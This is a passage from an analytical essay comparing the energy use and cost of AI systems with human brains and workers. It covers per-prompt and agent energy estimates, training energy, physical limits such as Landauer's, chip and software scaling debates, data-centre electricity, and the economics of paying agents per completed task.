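The Erasi equation gives very different answers if f is small. Nobody has measured f for general intelligence, but if it were 50, as an illustration, a machine could do one person's thinking on 600 watts. That is slightly less than the maximum power of one H100, a widely used AI chip. The table still uses Stiefel and Coggan's 12 watts and their margin of 3.

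| Value of f | To exceed one person | To exceed 50,000 experts | To exceed all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 trillion, as stated | 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> W | 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> W | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> W |
| 27 billion, a thousand times less | 9.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> W | 4.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> W | 7.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> W |
| 50, for illustration | 1.8 kilowatts | 90 megawatts | 14 trillion W |

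If f is 50, a machine that exceeds one person needs about as much power as an electric kettle. One that exceeds all of humanity needs about four times the world's electricity output, which averages roughly 3.5 trillion watts. Whether a superintelligence's energy use is acceptable can therefore depend on the choice of G, even for someone who rejects Stiefel and Coggan's value of f.

Exceeding the combined computation of 8 billion brains is a much harder standard than dominance, because most of those brains have similar abilities. A machine does not need 8 billion times the power to speak French better than 8 billion people. But one person may be too low a standard for a machine meant to outdo a whole field of science. The column for 50,000 experts is closer to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. They want the machine to finish in perhaps a tenth of the experts'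 time, which raises s to 10 and the power from 90 to 300 megawatts. Ostrovsky reports that Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1,700-megawatt data centre by early 2028.

### Energy per answer and per task

Measuring the energy machines use on actual tasks avoids having to guess f. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This figure includes the energy used by the AI chips, their host computers, idle machines and cooling, but not by training. A narrower method common in earlier studies would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Over the previous year, the energy used by the median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33.

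Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated a similar 0.31 watt-hours for a typical query to a large model. Their estimate rises to 3.91 watt-hours when the model reasons at length and the query becomes 15 times longer. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

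Agents use far more energy, because they call the model repeatedly and reread their earlier work each time. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens, or fragments of text. About 96% of those tokens came from the agent rereading earlier text. Hausfather estimates that the work used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, and that his median session used 600 watt-hours. The true figures could be about twice or half as large, because Anthropic does not publish how much energy its models use per token.

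Couch had earlier used a similar method in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). He worked out the energy per token from estimates for ordinary queries, then applied it to the records of his own Claude Code sessions. According to Hausfather, Couch's median session used about 41 watt-hours. Hausfather's sessions used much more, partly because he ran several agents at once on large data analyses.

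The table shows how long the same energy would run a 20-watt brain or a 100-watt body.

| Task | Watt-hours | Brain alone | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Long reasoning query | 3.91 | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Couch's median agent session | 41 | 2 hours | 25 minutes |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
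| Hausfather's median agent session | 600 | 30 hours | 6 hours |

If one ordinary prompt answers a question that would take a person ten minutes, the machine uses much less energy than the person's brain. A session like Hausfather's uses less energy than a brain only if it replaces more than 30 hours of work.

A person's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour working day, and the whole body uses about 0.8. Hausfather's agents averaged 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day, and Couch estimated his own use at about 1.3 (Hunner, 2026). Both figures are higher than a person's energy use over a working day, but the agents may have done more work than one person does in a day.

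Failed attempts also use energy. Suppose an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, in line with OpenAI's figure for its research agents, and uses 600 watt-hours on each attempt, like Hausfather's median session. It would then use an average of 600 ÷ 0.46, or about 1,300 watt-hours, per success. With Couch's figure of 41 watt-hours per attempt, the average would be 89. Over three hours, a person's brain would use 60 watt-hours and the whole body 300. On these assumptions, an agent uses between 1.5 and 22 times as much energy per success as a brain uses in three hours. People would use additional energy finding and correcting the failures.

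The best comparison depends on the question. For judging how much energy a complete thinker needs, the whole body's energy use is a fairer standard than the brain's, because a brain cannot work without a body. But people use nearly as much energy resting as thinking hard, so handing a task to a machine saves almost none of the energy a person uses. For someone trying to cut electricity use, nearly all of the machine's energy is therefore extra.

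The energy needed for a task also depends on which machine does it. In the Turing test, a judge asks questions to try to tell a machine from a person. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, proposes a version in which the judge also sees how much energy each answer used. In one of his examples, a person takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and a 20-watt brain uses 600 joules in that time. A chatbot that used as much energy as the median Gemini prompt would need 864 joules, while a pocket calculator needs less than a thousandth of a joule. An AI system that passes its sums to a calculator program still uses energy to read the question and decide what to do.

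All these figures are for tasks that machines can already do. Nobody can measure how much energy a machine needs to learn a job over several years as well as a person does, because no machine has done it. The brain may be exceptionally efficient at the abilities machines still lack, and this is the strongest version of step 3 of the sceptical argument that the measurements don't rule out. But the brain uses the same 20 watts for those abilities as for everything else it does, so its energy use is no evidence that they require far more computation.

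### Raising a person and training a model

A human body that uses an average of 100 watts consumes about 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310,000 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of chip time by the power of each chip, then adjusted for other hardware, cooling and how seldom chips run at full power. By this estimate, the training run used as much energy as the bodies of about 17,700 people use in their first 20 years.

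This comparison counts only the energy in people's food, not the energy used to grow and cook it or to heat homes and schools. The average American accounts for about 81 megawatt-hours of energy a year from all sources, based on the national figures that Epoch AI uses. Twenty years at that rate is 1,620 megawatt-hours, so the training run takes only as much energy as about 190 upbringings. Americans would use much of that energy even if they never learned a profession, so the larger figure overstates the energy needed to educate someone for work.

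Unlike a surgeon's training, a model's training can be copied, so the energy it took is spread over all the queries the copies answer. If Grok 4 answered a billion queries a day for a year, its training would add 0.85 watt-hours to each, more than three times the energy of the median Gemini prompt. At ten billion queries a day, it would add 0.085 watt-hours. Development also takes computing beyond the final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing that three AI companies, including OpenAI, paid for in research and development.

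The energy for an upbringing can also be spread over a career. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours, so 17.5 megawatt-hours comes to about 240 watt-hours per hour of work. The 17,700 people whose upbringings took as much energy as Grok 4's training would together work 1.3 billion hours. If all of the model's development used four times as much energy as the final training run, the model would have to do about five billion hours' worth of human work for its development energy to come to the same amount per hour. A model with a billion users would reach that total by doing five hours of work for each.

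Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in India in February 2026, when an interviewer asked about AI's use of electricity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman cited 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had "probably" already caught up by that measure.

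Sam Altman was probably right that AI has caught up with the brain in energy efficiency for short answers. In June 2025, he said that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, which would run a 20-watt brain for about a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer. But Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain what the figure covers. It also dates from before GPT-5. Agents have to be compared separately, and the estimates from Hausfather and Couch do not show that agents have caught up with the brain.

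Altman's point about evolution does not favour machines. If the energy that 100 billion people used over their lives counts towards human intelligence, it also counts towards AI, because people designed the models and wrote most of the text that the models learned from.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised Altman's remarks. Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, objected to equating a technology with a human being. His objection is fair if anyone treats raising a child as merely a way to produce a worker, but it does not affect whether a machine can do a task with less energy than a person.

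AI's total electricity use depends on how much people use it as well as on the energy per answer. At 20 watts each, 8 billion human brains draw 160 gigawatts, and the world's AI systems already draw tens of gigawatts. Hausfather notes that AI chips do about 150 times as much calculation per joule as they did in 2016, but that AI's total energy use has still risen because people use more computing as it gets cheaper.

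## How much further chips, software and power supply can go

Chips cannot keep doing more calculation per joule for ever, because physics sets a minimum for the heat that some steps of a calculation release. Today's chips are still far from that minimum, which makes step 3 of the sceptical argument easier to answer, but other obstacles may stop the improvement well before chips reach the minimum.

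### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. One way to derive the amount uses a box that contains a single gas molecule. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone must get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started, which they can do by slowly pushing in a piston from the right. One molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

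W = kT ln 2.

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule keeps none of this energy, and all of it leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the heat is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. A method that released less would break the second law of thermodynamics. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

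Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, converts this limit into FLOP. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing for intermediate steps raises the loss to 10 bits, which puts the limit at 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about 10<sup>13</sup>, so the limit is about three million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, above their efficiency. The Frontier supercomputer's figure of 80 billion FLOP per joule is lower because it covers a whole machine working with 64-bit numbers, which take far more energy to multiply. Forethought adds that Epoch AI expects present chip technology to improve efficiency about 200 times, or by roughly two of those orders of magnitude.

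The table shows what these figures would mean for a machine that did 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the median in the collection of brain estimates that Sandberg cited.

| Chips | FLOP per joule | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10<sup>13</sup> | 100 kilowatts |
| 200 times better | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 500 watts |
| At Forethought's limit | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.03 watts |

Ordinary circuits could not get close to the last row. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, and most gates discard information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits instead of 10, the gap would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Bits also need protection from thermal noise. The chance that noise flips a bit held in place by an energy E is roughly e<sup>−E/kT</sup> at each opportunity, so keeping it down to one in 10<sup>20</sup> requires an E of about 46 kT. That is 66 times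 the Landauer limit, and ordinary circuits lose this energy as heat whenever a bit changes. With both corrections, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 500, not far from Epoch AI's 200.

### Computing without erasing

The limit applies to erasing information, so a circuit that never erases any could in principle avoid it. A circuit that adds 3 and 4 and outputs only 7 erases information, because the inputs might have been 2 and 5. If it outputs both 3 and 7, subtraction recovers the 4, so the circuit can run backwards. Engineers call such a circuit reversible, but no reversible machine yet competes with ordinary chips.

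Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) warn in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that reversible computing can appear to use less energy than it does. In their example, a machine starts with a memory full of zeros and flips each zero whose matching bit in some data is a 1. This copies the data and releases almost no heat, but it uses up a blank memory, and erasing that memory for reuse takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. A machine that keeps reusing its memory must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it learns about its surroundings.

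For a model made of a trillion 8-bit numbers, which can hold no more than eight trillion bits, this minimum is about 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> joules. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, more than 22 orders of magnitude above that. Almost all the energy goes on the calculations that find the right numbers, which Takahashi and Hayashi's limit does not cover. They describe the limit as a conceptual yardstick and warn that the results depend on which environment a machine learns about and which energy flows are counted. Nobody can use it to work out how much power a superintelligence would need, but it does rule out the idea that thermodynamics makes learning require a lot of energy.

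### Moving data

Dettmers thinks progress will stop long before chips approach these limits, because chips must store and move data as well as calculate. A chip keeps data in caches of different sizes. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower, because the data have farther to travel. As transistors shrink, the cost of calculation falls faster than the cost of memory, and memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip capable of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, but it would be useless because memory could not supply data fast enough.

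Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second from its main memory. To write one fragment of text, a language model uses each of its internal numbers in one multiplication and one addition. If each number occupies one byte, the chip can read only enough numbers for 6.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, about a third of one per cent of its maximum. Serving 100 users at once raises this to about a third of the maximum, because the chip can use each number 100 times per read.

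Moving data also takes energy. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers. The Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so engineers may be able to reduce this energy use by improving wires and memory chips. But the time a signal takes to cross a given distance has a minimum, because nothing travels faster than light.

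Dettmers attributes the improvement in GPUs since 2018 to features such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Designers can make each change only once. Two more halvings would reduce 4-bit numbers to one bit, and Dettmers expects, based on his own research on low-precision numbers, that any further change will involve a trade-off. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

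He also compares chips with the human brain, which he thinks cannot grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed two such brains. This comparison weakens his argument more than it supports it, because a data centre is not limited to the energy one body can digest. Companies are already building data centres that will draw over a thousand megawatts.

### Unused capacity

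Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. State-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the calculation their chips could theoretically do, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips could produce.

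Training that uses 20% of the chips' capacity would run five times faster if it used all of it, and inference at 5% could run 20 times faster. Developers can make these large gains only once, like the features on Dettmers's list. Much of the waste in inference also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, which is that chips sit idle while they wait for data. His claim that chips have stopped getting much better for the money could be true even if Fu is right about how badly people use them. But Fu's figures weaken the forecast that improvement will end within two years, because a fivefold gain in training exceeds two doublings of hardware performance.

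### Better software

Software could matter more than chips or power supply. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better software, so a method that gets the same result with half the calculation doubles it. Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching a physical limit.

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
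2. Training GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup>, if it exceeded GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2.
3. If an operation in training is as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves five orders of magnitude.
4. A learner could also be much better than a person. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution designed their brains by blind search. A 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden puts the room for improvement here at another four to ten orders of magnitude.
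5. The total is 9 to 15, and the midpoint is 12.

Every step is weak. The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for about 30 years. With the 10<sup>18</sup> per second in the table above, a lifetime of learning would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the gap in step 3 would shrink from five orders of magnitude to two. GPT-6 did not exist when Forethought published the note, so its training compute was a guess. The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a structure that helps it learn, and the comparison doesn't account for how many more subjects a large model learns than a person does. The range in step 4 covers a factor of a million and rests on judgement. The brain is good evidence that some large improvement is possible, but the number 12 is little more than a guess at how large the improvement could be.

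Estimates of how fast software has improved so far disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. An improvement of twelve orders of magnitude is 40 halvings, which would take 20 to 27 years at that pace. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate the same improvement would take 7 to 10 years, but nobody knows whether either pace can last.

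Some software improvements also depend on hardware, because they help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new model design that saves only 10% in a small training run but is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If many improvements are like this, software progress will slow when training runs stop growing. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for the size of their runs to change much.

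Dettmers disagrees with Forethought about how much room for improvement is left. He believes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum and that even a superintelligence could not improve it much. But developers can also improve other parts of the software, including the data, the order of training and what a model does before it answers. Dettmers also warns that better research could turn the big companies' hardware from an asset into a liability, which would happen only if software could still improve a lot.

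### The forecast and the results of 2026

Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years in December 2025, and the first of them is now over. The best public evidence about it concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers test the result on text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, ..., p<sub>N</sub>, its loss is

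L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + ... + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N.

A model that assigned probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to three correct tokens would have a loss of (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.03. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the loss. The model in this example has a perplexity of 2.8, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

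*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on predicting the same code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considers progress in this kind of prediction the key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year, and at the later rate by about 17%.

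The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small and that Toby Ord suspects the change is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not be adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some of the progress between 2022 and 2025, but it could not explain a sudden improvement two years later.

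*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by an anonymous forum user, offers an ordinary explanation for the steep fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power that was already available for a larger run. If so, the fall was partly catching up and should not continue at the same rate. This fits Mowshowitz's view of the earlier years, in which he finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

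None of this settles whether chips have stopped improving, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. A company can get the same fall in loss by buying ten times as many chips, using chips that are ten times better or finding software that needs a tenth of the calculation. Only better chips would contradict Dettmers on hardware. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. That plot would distinguish better software from more calculation, but judging the claim about chips would also require the price of that calculation.

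Loss also does not measure the effects of training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling curve and stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

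Dettmers had also suggested, in a Twitter thread before his essay, that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvements after it. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 100% shows that he was wrong. It is too early to judge his forecast that scaling will become unaffordable by the end of 2027. He called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and wrote that the next two years needed to bring larger ones, which 2026 did.

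### Electricity

More chips need more power. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres of all kinds to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 114 gigawatts. James (2026), in *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*, gives a slightly lower projection of 945 terawatt-hours, close to what Japan uses today. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) also describes a doubling, which implies that data centres now use around 500 terawatt-hours. Even after doubling, they would use only about 3% as much electricity as the world now generates.

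That is a large amount to add in four years but a small share of the total. If emissions rise by 70% while electricity use doubles from the same starting point, each kilowatt-hour will cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now. Someone who judges AI by its effect on the climate may still find the increase unacceptable, regardless of what it can do.

AI's demand for power is growing faster than that of data centres as a whole. Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projected in August 2025 that AI in the United States could need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 5 gigawatts, and that the largest single training run could draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Contrary to Dettmers's forecast, Epoch AI had concluded a year earlier that power, chips and data would probably allow training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

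The main difficulty is that power supplies take longer to build than data centres. The IEA reported in April 2025 that a data centre can be running in two to three years, whereas a new transmission line takes four to eight in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and the agency thought that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, although gas turbines have long waiting lists too. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI ran a new data centre in Memphis partly on mobile gas turbines, and local residents objected to the pollution.

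The physical limit on energy is much farther away. Forethought starts from the estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025 and supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase humanity's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these increases would multiply AI's energy supply by 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude, and capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts, its share is already nearly 1% and can grow only 12 to 35 times before reaching 10% to 30%. The 3,000-fold increase is even less realistic, since it would require capturing about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet.

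### Physical limits and limits of speed and money

| Constraint | Kind | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from erasing bits | Physical, unless computing is reversible | About 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 4.5 if each operation erases 1,000 bits |
| Energy use of ordinary silicon circuits | Physical for this technology only | About two orders of magnitude |
| Moving data | Physical for delay; for energy, depends on the technology | Unknown |
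| Idle chips | Engineering | Up to 5 times in training, and 10 times or more in inference |
| Sunlight on Earth | Physical | About five orders of magnitude |
| Power lines, transformers and turbines | Speed and money | Several years' delay for many projects |

The constraints that matter over the next few years mostly affect how quickly companies can expand and what they have to pay, whereas Stiefel and Coggan treat energy as a barrier that present chips cannot cross at any price. Suppose that electricity for AI only doubles by the end of 2030, that software keeps cutting the computation needed to a third each year, and that chips stop improving altogether, as Dettmers expects. Effective compute would still grow about 160-fold (2 × 3<sup>4</sup>). If chips also kept becoming about 1.65 times more energy-efficient each year, the pace behind their 150-fold gain since 2016, it would grow 1,200-fold.

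If each equal step of improvement takes ten times the resources of the last, those totals allow about two and three steps respectively. The first case depends almost entirely on software, so it would fail if software progress slowed along with hardware growth. It would also change who can afford to take part, which the total doesn't show. When chips get no cheaper, a company that wants to do twice as much calculation with the same software must spend twice as much, and it will do so only if customers pay enough for the results.

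## What machine work costs compared with human work

Customers decide what to pay for AI partly by comparing it with other uses of the money, such as hiring a person. "Acceptable cost" in step 5 of the sceptical argument can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that a machine does the work for less than a person would charge for the same result. It can mean that the result is worth its price to some buyer, whatever a person would charge. Or it can mean that society can have the work done on the scale people want without giving up things they value more, such as cheap electricity or clean air.

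The answers can differ for the same machine. Suppose a company spends $5 million on computing to prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century, much as OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose also that checking an invoice costs $3 with an AI system and $2 with a clerk.

| Meaning of acceptable cost | A proof for $5 million | An invoice check for $3 |
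|---|---|---|
| Cheaper than a person | Nobody knows, because no person has managed it | No |
| Worth its price to some buyer | Yes, if one buyer values the proof at more than $5 million | Only if speed or convenience is worth the extra dollar |
| Affordable for society | Yes, since it happens once | Depends on the number of invoices |

A sceptic who says that nobody will ever run a machine that surpasses people at everything has to show that it would not be worth its price to anyone. Showing that people would do the same work for less is not enough, because one rich company or government might pay for the machine anyway. The price of human work is more useful for predicting how widely people will use the machine.

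### The price of a completed task

A machine that fails half the time costs at least twice as much per success as per attempt, and somebody has to find out which attempts failed. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a good result is

(a + v) / p.

This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. If a person would charge H for the job, the machine is cheaper when

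a + v < pH.

The same condition applies if a buyer lets the machine try once and hires the person if it fails, because the average cost is then a + v + (1 − p)H.

OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At $120 an hour, a person would charge $360 for a three-hour task, so each agent attempt replaces an average of $166 of human work. If an attempt costs $11, the agent saves money only if checking takes less than 77 minutes. Making the agent free would raise that limit by less than six minutes. For work like this, buyers gain more from agents that succeed more often, or whose results are quicker to check, than from cheaper agents.

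GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 better than the typical human tester, but it cost more per game. The software shows whether a player has won, so no human has to check the results. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run in which the model scored 99.9%, or about $340 for each of the roughly 55 games. The foundation paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. If testers completed half the games they tried, each completed game cost about $31 (12.78 ÷ 0.5 + 5), so the model cost about 11 times as much.

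For anyone choosing between a person and a machine, the tester's fee is the better figure to compare with the machine's cost, because nobody can hire a person for the price of the electricity their brain would use. ARC Prize suggests a comparison with that electricity, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

In the standard setup, the model cost less and scored higher with the most reasoning before each move ($26,098 and 62.7%) than with none ($49,791 and 35.2%). The model presumably wastes moves when it doesn't think ahead, and the foundation pays for it to reread the game at every move.

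When success is rare, most of the money goes to failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra has solved 5 of 68 open mathematical problems. Two of its successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but all its attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. That would pay a mathematician on $75,000 a year for seven months. It may still be a bargain, since the problems had gone unsolved for much longer than seven months.

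Prices at the frontier can also be a poor guide to prices a year later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in December 2024 when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on the first ARC test. The philosopher Toby Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought someone on a website for odd jobs would solve such a task for less than $5. The winning entry in the following year's competition, described in *ARC Prize 2025*, cost $0.20 per task on a harder version of the test. It solved 24% of the tasks, so it cost $0.83 per solved task. Running it again would probably not have solved many of the others, because it lacked the ability to solve them.

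### What agents cost as tasks get longer

AI agents could become capable of longer and longer tasks while becoming too expensive to use for them. Ord looked for signs of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that plots agents' time horizons against the money spent on each task. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. By this measure, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

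Each agent has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost as little as $0.40 for each hour the task would take a human, while o3 cost at least $40. Beyond that length, the hourly cost rises. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would leave practical uses further and further behind METR's trend.

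These figures are probably much too high. Ord warned that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive older one. His method also divides the most an agent may spend on any task by the agent's time horizon. A few successes on tasks of four hours or more can raise the horizon, so the budget has to be large enough for those tasks, even though most tasks cost far less. Judging by METR's records of the tokens each run used, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29. Across successive models, successful runs near the limit of a model's ability cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share has not been rising.

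The successful runs may be the easier ones, so 3% is probably too low for a typical task. But the trend matters more here than the level. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent's bill can grow. The agent may take on larger tasks, or its price may rise relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an agent used to do a one-hour job for $4 when a person would have charged $120. If it now does an eight-hour job for $32, it still charges about 3% of the human price, which has risen to $960. If it needs $400 for that job, it charges 42% of the human price, and another increase of that size would make it far more expensive than a person. For machines to stay cheaper than people, only the second kind of growth has to stop eventually.

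Checking limits the length of tasks more than the agent's price does. As before, suppose an agent with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2<sup>−t/h</sup>. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price and checking costs 10%, the agent saves money when

2<sup>−t/h</sup> > 0.13,

which is true for tasks up to 2.9 times as long as its horizon. If the agent were free, the limit would rise only to 3.3 times the horizon. Doubling the horizon would double the limit.

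### Paying for improvements instead of answers

Many jobs have no definite end because more work always improves the result. For these, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person for the same money on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones.

METR compared the cost of machine and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The record in March 2026 was 85.56 seconds. Answers from two frequent contributors implied that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and gave AI agents the same starting program and access to 32 powerful chips.

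After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. An agent with a $3,000 horizon achieves what a person would for that money, an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second. With further spending, the agent's progress slows while people continue to improve at roughly the same rate.

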